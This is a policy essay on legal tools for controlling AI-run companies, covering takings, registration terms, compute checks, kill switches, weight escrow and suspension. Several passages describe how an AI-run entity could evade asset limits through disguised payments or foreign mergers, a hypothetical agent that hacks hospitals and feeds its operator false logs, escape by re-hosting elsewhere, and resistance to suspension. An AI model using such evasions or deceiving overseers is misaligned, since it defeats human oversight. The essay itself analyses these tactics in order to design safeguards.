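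A government usually owes nothing for a law that merely makes a business less valuable. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in one district, although a brickyard owner there said it would cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000. Since 1978 the Court has weighed three things when an owner claims that a regulation amounts to a taking: how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner had when investing, and what kind of action the government took. A rule that left land with no economic use would normally require compensation, but the Court has been less protective of property other than land.

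Suppose a law that made AI firms test their models before release cut one firm's value from $860 billion to $500 billion. The owners would probably receive nothing for the loss. If the government later took over the firm, it would owe them about $500 billion. This might tempt a government to regulate first and buy afterwards. Courts try to ignore any fall in value that the planned seizure itself caused, but it could be hard to tell how much of the $360 billion loss was due to the seizure and how much to the law.

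Copying a model's weights might count as a taking even though the firm would keep its own copy. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and much of a trade secret's value comes from competitors not having it. If a government gave the weights to other firms, the owners would have a strong claim to compensation.

Owners can claim much less once a firm depends on state money. When Britain nationalised Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. The valuer concluded that the shares were worth nothing, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint in 2012. A state that waits for a firm to run out of cash may therefore get it almost free, though the public may suffer from the collapse in the meantime.

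### When the investor is foreign

Foreign owners often have a second set of rights under investment treaties, in which each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to pay market value if it expropriates them. An investor can usually take a claim to an international tribunal instead of the state's own courts. American owners could use such a treaty against many of the countries where their firms operate, but not against the US government.

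Tribunals also distinguish seizure from ordinary regulation, but they look closely at what a state has promised. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay, which had required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet but had never promised to keep its tobacco rules unchanged. Argentina had promised gas companies that their prices would follow the dollar, then ended the arrangement during its economic crisis in 2002. A tribunal found that Argentina had not expropriated CMS, an American investor, but still ordered it to pay $133 million for breaking its commitments.

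An award against a state can be harder to collect than to win. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia refused, and the shareholders have spent years trying to seize its property in other countries.

### Argentina's thirty-year promise

Argentina is considering new promises of this kind in an investment bill, the Súper RIGI. Its existing scheme, the 2024 RIGI, offers tax benefits, thirty years of stable rules and international arbitration to projects worth at least $200 million. By June 2026 the government had approved 16 projects with planned investment of nearly $30 billion, according to ABC Color's *Avanza en el Parlamento argentino proyecto para nuevo régimen de incentivo* (2026).

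The new scheme would cover projects of at least $1 billion in industries that barely exist in Argentina, including large AI data centres. Río Negro's *Ley de Cabotaje y Súper RIGI* (2026) lists a 15% tax on profits, down from 25% under the existing scheme, and stable tax, customs, currency and regulatory rules for thirty years. Impacto Castex describes the guarantee in stronger terms, saying that no tax, currency, economic or environmental law could change if that hurt an approved project's profits, and that foreign tribunals could settle disputes. Congress could presumably still change these laws for everyone else.

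The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The lower house passed it in June by 130 votes to 106, but Senate committees approved an amended text on 20 November. Perfil's *Qué dicen la Ley de cabotaje y el Super RIGI* (2026) explains that the lower house must therefore vote on it again. The government put the bill on the agenda for a special session running until 31 December.

Supporters say Argentina's habit of changing its rules has driven investors away, so it has to offer more certainty than other countries. The argument is partly persuasive, since a government can't tax or regulate a data centre that nobody builds. The opposition deputy Diego Giuliano objects in C5N's *Diputados le dio luz verde al Súper RIGI* that the guarantee would last through eight presidencies and sixteen compositions of Congress.

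The guarantee would limit Argentina more than the settlement of 1833 limited Britain. Parliament promised the Company's shareholders an income for forty years but remained free to change how India was governed, so it could take over the Company's territories in 1858 without breaking its promise. Argentina would be promising not to change many of the rules. Suppose it approved a data centre in 2027 and in 2030 adopted a safety rule that cost the centre $50 million a year. Over the remaining 27 years, the loss would come to $1.35 billion, more than the minimum investment. Whether the owner could recover that would depend on the final wording of the law and on the tribunal.

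An AI-run entity might benefit from a guarantee it does not hold. If it rented computers in an approved data centre and a new law forced the centre to drop such customers, the centre's owner could have a claim against Argentina.

### When there is nobody to pay

An ownerless entity has no shareholders who could lobby against a takeover or demand a share of the price. It also has none for a government to win over, as Parliament won over the Company's shareholders. The government might still gain some support by promising to pay the entity's lenders and suppliers, who would otherwise have reason to defend it.

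The entity itself could claim compensation, however, because American law protects a company's property as well as a person's. If a government took a $2 billion data centre from an ownerless entity, it might have to pay the entity that amount. The AI system running the entity could then spend the money on computers in another country, leaving the entity as rich as before but much harder for the government to reach.

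Dissolving the entity first would avoid this in most cases. A liquidator would sell the entity's assets, pay its creditors and distribute the rest. In Britain, the Crown would get anything left undistributed, but it can refuse burdensome property, such as contaminated land. American states have their own rules for ownerless property. If the assets were in several countries, each country's courts would probably deal with those on its own territory, as English courts did in the 1930s with the London property of Russian banks that the Soviet government had dissolved.

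The entity's founders could make this harder by naming a recipient for the surplus, such as a foundation or another AI-run company. In Bayern's arrangement of two companies that own each other, dissolving one would send its surplus to the other. A state would need to dissolve both together and have a rule for what remained after each had paid the other. If the companies were registered in different countries, one government could not do this alone.

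An unregistered system can't own property, so its assets legally belong to someone else or to nobody. The person who started it might have a claim, and so might anyone it cheated. American prosecutors can bring a case against property without first convicting its owner, a procedure called civil forfeiture. One such case, *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, concerned bitcoins worth about $1 billion when agents seized them in 2020. But prosecutors must connect the property to a crime. They also need access to it, which they had in that case because the hacker who held the bitcoins had agreed to give them up. If only an AI system has the key to a wallet, the state may be unable to spend the contents even after a court awards them to it.

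## Conditions written into an entity's legal form

Parliament could keep adding conditions to the East India Company's privileges because the Company still needed those privileges. An AI-run entity might need its home state only at the beginning, so a legislature could set conditions at registration, while the entity has little money and nobody relies on it. These conditions would not bind unregistered systems.

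### A fixed term

A government could register an entity for a few years and let the registration lapse unless legislators vote to renew it. The Company faced a vote like this every twenty years from 1793 to 1853. A fixed term partly replaces the time that governments had to respond when a company grew slowly, because it sets a date when legislators must review the entity even if nothing has gone wrong.

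A charter with a fixed term expires if legislators can't agree to renew it. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States for twenty years in 1791. In 1811 the Senate tied on renewal, the vice-president voted against it, and the bank closed. If the charter had run until Congress repealed it, the same tie would have kept the bank open. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new federal charter for the bank's successor in 1832, but the successor obtained a charter from Pennsylvania in 1836 and operated until it failed in 1841.

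An entity can escape a fixed term by moving to another registry, or by becoming so hard to do without that renewal is a formality. Congress has extended the National Flood Insurance Program for short periods more than thirty times since 2017, partly because a lapse disrupts house sales in flood zones.

The term also has to suit the entity's growth. An entity that doubled its assets every year would be eight times as large after three years, so the state would need some power to step in before the term ended.

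### A human officer and a bond

The register could require each entity to name a human officer who is personally liable for specified duties, and to post a bond that the state keeps if the entity breaks the rules. The officer would give the state a person to hold accountable, as Parliament could hold men like Hastings accountable because they wanted to live in Britain.

Since 2016 British banks have had to record which senior manager is responsible for what. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. He had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier, although he had not written the software himself. The case is a useful precedent for AI-run entities because someone overseeing an AI manager would be in a similar position.

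The bond helps when an entity has too little within a court's reach for fines to work. In the earlier example, the poorer entity had $300,000 within reach and needed more than $800,000 at stake before it would obey, so a bond of slightly over $500,000 would have been enough. An insurer that posted the bond would have its own reason to inspect the entity.

Governments often let bonds become too small to cover the risk, though. The minimum bond for an oil or gas lease on US federal land stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, by which time cleaning up a single well could cost several times that.

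Professional nominees are probably a bigger weakness. In the late 1990s, the roughly 600 residents of Sark, a small Channel Island, held an estimated 15,000 company directorships. A legislature could cap how many entities one officer may serve, and suspend any entity whose officer resigns without a replacement.

### An identity for every agent

An officer and a bond are no use if nobody can tell which entity acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' AI agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network, and no company claims the AI agent that approved the change.

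Parliament could easily identify the Company, because everyone knew its name and address. To make AI agents as easy to identify, a law could require every agent doing business to carry a digital credential from a registered entity, as in the A-corp proposal, and treat anything done without the credential as legally void. Arbel and colleagues compare the task of linking an agent to a human with the identity checks that banks run on customers.

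Financial regulators did something similar for companies after the 2008 crisis, when they introduced a 20-character code for entities that trade in financial markets. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to refuse many trades for corporate clients that don't have a code.

Voiding an act works as a penalty when an entity wants courts to enforce a contract. It does little against break-ins or fraud, because the agent gains whether or not the act is legally valid. The register also has to be accurate, but LoPucki wrote in 2018 that most American states sold companies to anonymous buyers.

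### Limits on size and business

The Company grew slowly and was often in debt, which kept it from outgrowing the British state. A register could limit an AI-run entity's growth directly by capping its assets, requiring permission for subsidiaries and confining it to named lines of business.

American states once routinely wrote conditions into a company's legal form. New York's 1811 law on manufacturing companies capped each company's capital at $100,000 and its life at twenty years. But from the late 1880s New Jersey let companies own shares in other companies, and many of the country's largest industrial groups registered there. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies moved to Delaware.

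A cap on a company's assets can hold if a regulator monitors the company closely. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It lifted the cap in 2025, once the bank had improved its controls. Examiners were already monitoring the bank's books, but an entity that dealt mainly in software and crypto-assets would be harder to value.

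The limit on subsidiaries is at least as important as the cap on assets. LoPucki cites Bayern, who compares legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on. An AI system with one company could form nine more, and each could stay under the cap. It could also rent computers instead of buying them, so a good rule would limit yearly spending as well as assets.

### Politics and public functions

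Parliament stayed free to act against the Company partly because its supporters there were divided. A register could aim to keep legislatures free to act against AI-run entities by banning those entities from political spending. Banning them from running courts, police forces or tax offices would keep them from becoming company-states.

Both bans have precedents. Since 1954 American charities have had to stay out of election campaigns to keep their tax exemption. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law allowing a privately run prison, because it gave a profit-making company power over people's liberty.

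In the United States, the ban on political spending might not survive a constitutional challenge. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state can require companies to give up political speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. In 2025, campaigners in Montana proposed that the state avoid this problem by never giving companies the power to spend on politics. A court might still see that as the same ban.

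The ban on public functions would be easier to defend in court but also easier to evade. A tax office, for example, could keep a human head who approved whatever the entity recommended. Auditors could look for this by checking how often officials overruled the entity.

### A price agreed at registration

The 1833 settlement fixed what the Company's shareholders would receive if Parliament bought them out. A state could require AI-run entities to adopt a similar formula when they register, so that their owners couldn't delay a takeover by arguing about the price.

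In Britain, an 1844 act let the government buy any new railway after 21 years, for 25 times its average annual profit over the previous three years. The government never used the option, and nationalised the railways in 1948 on other terms. An 1882 act let local authorities buy private electricity companies after 21 years for the value of their equipment, with nothing for future profits. Investors complained that the price was too low to make building worthwhile, and Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888.

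Under a formula based on profits, an AI manager that expected a takeover could raise the price by cutting maintenance and research for three years. The economist Arnold Harberger suggested in the 1960s that owners should declare the value of their property for tax purposes and then have to sell to anyone who offered that much. With a 1% tax, an owner who declared $400 million instead of $100 million would pay an extra $3 million a year.

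That payout formula works for an AI-run firm with human owners. If the entity had no owners, the AI system would receive the money, so the formula should instead pay off creditors and leave the rest with the state.

### A breach in month ten

Suppose a state registers an entity for three years with an asset limit of $50 million and a $5 million bond. The entity must file accounts within a month of the end of each quarter and has two months to correct a breach. It starts with $20 million in assets, which grow by 10% a month.

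| End of month | Assets | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $47 million | The quarterly accounts show the entity within its limit. |
| 10 | $52 million | The entity breaches the limit. |
| 12 | $63 million | The next quarter ends. |
| 13 | $69 million | The registry receives the accounts and orders the entity back under $50 million. |
| 15 | $84 million | The deadline passes. The registry keeps the bond, suspends the entity's credential and can use the purchase formula. |

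By the deadline the entity is about two thirds over its limit, even though everyone has followed the timetable. The fixed term alone would have been much worse, because the entity would have had about $618 million by month 36.

Losing the $5 million bond would not deter the entity much, because the $34 million above the limit brings in about $3.4 million a month, enough to recover the bond in roughly six weeks. Suspending the entity's credential is the serious penalty, since it could then make no valid contracts.

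A human-owned firm could comply with a limit on what it owns by paying the excess to its owners, but they could use that money to start a second entity, so the limit has to cover everything the same people own. An ownerless entity has nobody to pay, so the rules would have to make it sell assets and hand over the proceeds. Otherwise, it might meet the limit by giving money to another AI-run company.

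The entity could avoid detection altogether. If it paid a foreign company $10 million for a software licence in month ten, its accounts would show $42 million. The registry would have to find out who controlled the foreign company and whether the licence was worth the price. The human officer would be liable for a false report, but might not understand the payment either.

The entity could also use the two months allowed for correction to escape, either by merging into a foreign company or by asking a court to suspend the order and continuing to grow during the case. A better rule would automatically freeze mergers, moves abroad and unusual payments from the day of the breach, and require the officer to report the breach within days. But a minister might grant a waiver if hospitals used the entity's services, and no wording of the rule can fully prevent that.

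### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have denied AI legal personhood instead of attaching conditions to it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to do so in twelve states since 2022, and four that had become law as of September 2026, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

The wording of the Idaho and Utah provisions differs in important ways. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The Utah Legislature's text (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and covers the rights of companies as well as those of people.

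North Dakota's law is weaker. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that legislators removed the prohibition from the original bill and left only a definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. Tennessee's law also defines the word, excluding algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", according to a summary by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. On Liebman's distinction, two of the state laws are therefore bans and two are definitions.

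None of the four clearly stops an AI system from running a company. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* keeps organisations within the meaning of "person", and the state's *Other general definitions* counts limited liability companies as organisations. In Tennessee, the sponsors complained about robots becoming chief executives, according to the House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, counted corporations and firms as persons and didn't regulate who manages them. The definitions may keep an AI system out of a post that company law reserves for a "person", but Bayern's method doesn't require the system to hold any post.

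Ohio's *House Bill 469* goes further and would also bar AI systems from leading a business, owning property or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill was still in committee in April 2026.

A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives shows how hard it is to guarantee that a human is responsible for an AI system. It defines the system's owner as any person, corporation or other legal entity that controls or operates it. A company with no owners could fit that definition, and the AI's "owner" would then be the company that the AI runs.

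These laws have had broad support. The Tennessee House passed its bill by 93 votes to 2, and Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Oklahoma bill seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) names a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI measures. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post summarising a study of the bills, reports that many of the bills have nearly identical wording and that there was almost no organised opposition.

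### Whether to refuse legal form or require it

Part of the case for refusing AI systems legal form is that companies could use it to avoid blame. Brakel argues that a company could set up an AI entity to take risks the company would not take itself, then let the entity fail. If AI systems remain tools, the companies that make them stay responsible. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights.

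LoPucki gives a more practical reason. A company gives a program a name under which it can trade, open accounts and build up wealth without customers knowing that no human is in charge. On this view, registering the program makes a dangerous system more capable.

Supporters of registration reply that a state can find, tax, sue and dissolve a registered entity far more easily than a program with no legal form. A registered entity that owned property could also face the direct penalties that Arbel and colleagues propose. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge could cut such an entity off from computing power. It also argues that the state bans are too early, and that narrower laws, such as one against AI voting, would address particular dangers better.

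The effect of refusing AI systems a legal form depends largely on whether they can operate without one. If they need bank accounts and enforceable contracts, refusal keeps them inside firms that people own, where somebody can be sued. Otherwise, the state has neither a register entry nor a bond for them. Nobody knows how many systems would fall into each group, and the proportion could change as crypto-assets become easier to spend.

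The two camps agree more than they appear to, since an A-corp's disclosed human owners would meet much of Brakel's concern about accountability. A state could register human-owned AI-run firms under strict terms and refuse ownerless ones. Some people would then register as owners of entities they didn't really control, but a court could still question and punish them. Registering an ownerless entity gives the state something to sue, but also gives the AI system rights it can use against the state. That seems a poor trade while it is still hard for such systems to operate without legal form, but it may become a better one if they stop needing it.

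### Refusing recognition to foreign entities

Strict terms achieve little if an entity can register in a lax country and do business as before, as LoPucki warns it can. Even if the lax country changes nothing, a state can respond by recognising a foreign AI-run entity only when its home country imposes equivalent terms.

As early as 1839, the US Supreme Court held that a company exists only under the law that created it, and that other states let it do business there as a courtesy they can withdraw. Later decisions stopped states from using this power to shut out interstate trade, so Congress could now use it more effectively than a state such as Idaho could.

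German courts were stricter. They looked at where a company's managers worked, and would not accept a company run from Germany as a valid foreign company. The European Court of Justice ended this practice for companies from other EU countries in rulings between 1999 and 2003. Germany's highest civil court still applied the rule to a Swiss company in 2008, treating it as a partnership whose members were personally liable. An ownerless entity has no members, so a modern statute would have to make anyone who acts for it in the country liable instead.

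Countries with large markets can push others to accept their terms. Under a 2010 law, the United States withholds 30% of certain American payments to foreign banks that refuse to report their American customers. More than 100 jurisdictions have since made agreements to ease reporting. Argentina could not apply similar pressure alone, and a small country that refused recognition might only lose a supplier.

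Treaties could make it hard for a state to refuse recognition to a foreign AI-run company. A 1954 treaty obliges Germany to recognise American companies, so Germany could not easily refuse an AI-run company from Delaware. The company could also operate through a compliant local subsidiary, so officials would have to check who controls the whole group. And if it sold software over the internet to customers who paid in advance, it might never need the country's courts.

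Non-recognition should also stop an entity from suing but not from being sued. If the entity did not exist in law for any purpose, a customer it had cheated might have nobody to sue. Many American states already apply this rule to out-of-state companies that fail to register with them, and let those companies sue once they register.

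## Control over the computers, accounts and services an entity needs

An AI-run entity that ignores its registry still has to rent computers, hold money and buy services, mostly from firms that people run. A state can put duties on those firms instead of on the entity. This could work even against an unregistered system, because the firm hosting it usually has an address, staff and property that a court can reach.

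### Customer checks for computer hosts

Under a full licensing scheme, a company would need a licence to rent out large amounts of computing power. Before opening an account, it would have to identify the customer and whoever controlled the customer. It would also have to report suspicious use, and could lose its licence if it skipped the checks.

China comes closest to this. Its cloud providers need a telecoms licence, and its cybersecurity law requires many online services to check customers' real identities. In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The AGORA database lists the rule as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). One objection is that American providers could lose business if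 no other country required the same checks (Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*). A much weaker bill, from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026)).

A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

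Parts of this rule would be useful against AI-run entities. It applies worldwide, even to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so the data centre risks losing its supply of chips.

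But the rule is designed to identify Chinese parent companies, not AI managers, and an ownerless entity registered in Delaware may have no parent. The system on four rented servers uses 32 chips, less than a twentieth of the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary businesses, and the system could still stay below it by splitting its use among several hosts. Customer checks are therefore much more likely to find large entities than small ones.

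A court might also strike the rule down. The agency that issued it had previously advised that providing computing power was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it more authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) supporting such a bill said the agency had no authority under current law to require a licence.

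Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, with mixed results. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from foreign customers, much of it suspicious, passed through Danske Bank's small Estonian branch.

### Orders to suspend a system

In November 2026 California's government proposed a power to halt dangerous AI models. Going by UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, it would work roughly like this:

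1. The developer prepares a shutdown procedure with its cloud providers, and independent bodies test it regularly.
2. If a model becomes dangerous, the developer has to contain it.
3. If the developer can't or won't, and there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, state officials order a halt. The order takes effect at once.
4. The developer can challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction.
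5. Officials lift the order once the danger has passed, and the state's emergency office investigates.

California doesn't have this power yet. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the plan as a blueprint for legislation, and legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict or recall a general-purpose model, and fine developers that refuse.

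A duty on developers may not be enough for an AI-run entity, because the developer may no longer control the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in leased data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The developer cannot switch the agent off, and the firm notices nothing wrong. The data centre's operator could still disconnect the agent, but might refuse to do so without a court order.

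Cutting a site's power is a poor substitute for the operator's cooperation. Colgan and colleagues conclude that no American official could lawfully get a site's power cut quickly. They also cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. They see the courts as the realistic route, though a slow one, if private firms don't act voluntarily.

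Officials also need to know which organisation to give orders to. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that different organisations control the chips, the network and the model, and that each can act narrowly or broadly. Blocking one internet address does far less damage than disconnecting a data centre, but it may not stop an agent that has already escaped.

American courts have bound intermediaries in this way before. In 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Virginia to order 277 internet domains cut off because unknown people were using them to control Waledac, a network of hijacked computers. The court did not require that they be warned first. The order disabled most of the network, but a successor that shared some of its code appeared within about a year. A court can therefore act against a system whose owner is unknown if someone can identify the hosts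 or domains to name in the order.

### Supervised accounts

A state could require an AI-run entity to keep its money at approved banks. These banks would send the regulator a record of payments, hold payments above a set size until a person approved them, and freeze the entity's accounts on a court's order. Anthropic similarly kept the means of payment away from the AI agent it had running a shop.

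Supervised accounts for AI-run entities are still only an idea, but freezing orders are common. Since 2018, a British magistrates' court has been able to freeze an account for up to two years on reasonable suspicion that the money in it comes from crime or is intended for use in crime. The police can apply for an order without telling the account holder.

Ordering an entity's hosts to shut it down stops it faster than freezing its account. The four-server system pays about $58,000 a month in rent, and if its hosts bill monthly, it could keep running for weeks after a freeze before anyone noticed an unpaid bill. A freeze is more useful for stopping an entity from renting replacements or sending its savings abroad, but it should still let the entity pay for services that the public needs.

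### A copy held by a custodian

A state that wants to keep a service running needs the model's weights, and the entity might refuse to hand them over. A law could require the entity to deposit them in advance with an independent custodian, along with training data, documentation and passwords, and to update the deposit with each new version. The custodian would periodically run its copy of the model to check that it worked, and would release the deposit only when agreed conditions were met.

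Software customers have long arranged privately for a third party to hold a program's source code in case the supplier fails. A requirement to deposit such material can fail if nobody enforces it, as happened with internet domain names. ICANN, which oversees domain names, required the companies that sell them to deposit their customer records, but did little to check that they had. When one seller, RegisterFly, collapsed in 2007, ICANN had to sue for the records while customers were losing their names. It then set up a compulsory deposit programme.

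The closest existing commitment for AI is voluntary. Alexander and Simon note that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This promise does not give the state a copy. A compulsory deposit would create a security risk, because a custodian holding many companies' weights would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign spies.

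### Standby operators

Someone also has to be ready to run the service. Under a step-in right, a named operator would take control of the entity's accounts, contracts and computers once the regulator declared that an agreed trigger, such as a missed safety deadline, had occurred. The entity would get the service back if it fixed the problem, or lose it permanently if it didn't.

The British government has taken over rail services from private operators several times. In 2009 National Express could no longer afford its contract for the East Coast main line, and a state company took over in November. It ran the trains until 2015, and the state took over again when the next private operator failed in 2018. Passengers noticed little because the drivers, trains and timetable stayed the same. The government also had several months' warning in 2009.

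The arrangement can be expensive, as energy regulation shows. When high wholesale prices bankrupted more than 25 British suppliers in 2021 and 2022, the regulator moved over two million households to other companies without cutting them off. The National Audit Office put the cost at about £2.7 billion, or £94 for every household in Britain. Another failed supplier, Bulb, had more customers than any competitor was willing to take on, so the government paid administrators to run it.

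A standby operator for an AI-run entity would face the same difficulty with size and, unlike a railway operator, would not inherit experienced drivers. It would need enough computers, a working copy of the model or a substitute, and staff who had practised the handover. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude even though other companies sold similar models. For a small digital service, the domain-name system may be a better precedent than the railways. ICANN keeps emergency operators under contract, and in 2017 one of them took over the .wed domain from a failing company.

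### Continuity plans

Since the financial crisis of 2008, large American banks have had to file plans for their own failure, often called living wills. A plan covers the services that must continue, the staff and contracts they depend on, and how the rest of the bank would close. An AI-run entity's plan would also have to include where its weights and logs were, which competitors could replace it, and how long its customers could manage without it.

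Regulators have to be willing to reject bad plans. In 2016, American regulators found that five of the country's eight largest banks did not have credible plans for being wound down if they failed. Even a good plan may go unused. Credit Suisse had one when it ran into trouble in March 2023, but the Swiss government feared that using it would harm the markets, so it arranged a sale to UBS over a weekend instead.

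Part of this approach already applies to AI. Since January 2025 an EU law has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support their critical work. Because the customer has to make the plan, the rule can work even if the supplier is an uncooperative AI-run entity. A capable AI manager could easily write a convincing plan that didn't work, so regulators could test the plans by having customers operate without the supplier for a day.

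### Suspension and deletion

A state that suspends an AI system can restart it later, which it can't do after deleting the only copy. Alexander and Simon argue that this difference would let a state keep an off-switch even for AI systems with rights. They don't think any current system qualifies for such rights, and they take no position on whether anyone should build one that does.

One argument rests on the assumption that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continued existence. Deletion would violate that right, but suspension would not as long as someone preserved the weights and the system's current state, because the same system could later resume. It would lose only some liberty, which states already restrict through quarantine, pretrial detention and involuntary psychiatric commitment. Courts that balance rights look for the least restrictive effective measure, and suspension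 would be enough in almost every dangerous situation.

Under one proposed procedure, a trusted monitoring AI, which has no rights itself, quickly suspends a system that shows signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case, and a representative the system chose in advance speaks for it. The government may have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals, because a permanent suspension would amount to deletion.

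Alexander and Simon respond to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who worry that AI rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon's legal argument is convincing, because courts often let governments detain people who have far stronger rights than anyone proposes for AI.

They also consider whether a capable system might resist suspension whatever the law says. They argue that a guarantee of being switched on again gives the system less reason to resist, because it loses less by being suspended. This holds only if the system believes the guarantee and its goals can wait. A system that wanted to win a market this year would lose a lot from a two-year suspension.

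Another objection is that the state would be suspending systems for harm they had not yet done. Alexander and Simon accept that this may be the most controversial part of their proposal, but cite no-fly lists and the detention of sex offenders judged likely to reoffend as precedents. They also concede that some risk would remain after a system's release. Regular reviews may add to that risk, because a persuasive system would get several chances to win over the board. The monitoring AI could also miss problems if, like Anthropic's executive agent, it shared the blind spots of the system it monitored.

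Suspending a system is useful even if the system has no rights, because suspension preserves evidence and a judge could reasonably order it on weaker proof than deletion would need.

### Abuse by governments

A government could also use all these powers to silence a critic, reward a friendly company or seize valuable technology. Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to use AI for a coup, and a federal court has found that the Trump administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The penalties under discussion can be severe. Under one House bill, companies that broke a pause on AI development would lose their charters and face forfeiture of their assets, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan 2026), a column hostile to the idea. The bill had not had a hearing or a vote by early November. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have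 a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

| Safeguard | Delay before the state can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court order in advance | Hours to weeks | The judge may hear only the government's side |
| Court review afterwards | None | A wrongful order does harm before the hearing |
| Time limit | None | Officials may renew the order routinely |
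| Legislative vote afterwards | None | A majority may support its own government |
| Agreement of several bodies | As long as the slowest body needed takes | One leader may appoint them all |

Canada tried some of these safeguards in February 2022, when the government declared an emergency over protests by truckers. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency a week later by 185 votes to 151, and the government ended it two days after that. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable and that the financial measures had breached constitutional rights. The time limit and the vote may have kept the emergency short, but the ruling came too late to protect the account holders.

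Time limits on a government takeover are weak if the executive can extend them alone. For example, American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A stronger rule would end a takeover unless legislators voted to continue it.

Requiring several bodies to agree can make abuse much less likely without making action much slower. Suppose a custodian encrypts an entity's weights and splits the key among five bodies, any three of which can unlock them. If each body independently has a 90% chance of responding in time, the chance that at least three do is about 99%, compared with 90% for a single keyholder. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to an abusive request, the chance that at least three do is under 1%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. These figures no longer hold if the bodies aren't independent. For example, a president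 who could dismiss the heads of all five would effectively control the key.

How long a state can wait depends on what it is trying to stop. An entity that doubles in size every four months grows by only about 4% in a week, so a court can usually hear both sides before a takeover. But a week can be too long when the threat is a break-in. The activity behind the Hugging Face attack took place within about six days. American surveillance law offers a compromise, because in an emergency the attorney general can approve a national-security wiretap immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. Officials could be allowed to suspend a system briefly on the same terms. They should need a judge's approval to run its services and legislation to keep them, since those steps are less urgent and much harder to reverse.

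### Hardware outside cooperating states

None of these controls work on computers in a country that won't help. Al Bayan reports an admission in California's plan that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Colgan and colleagues say that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

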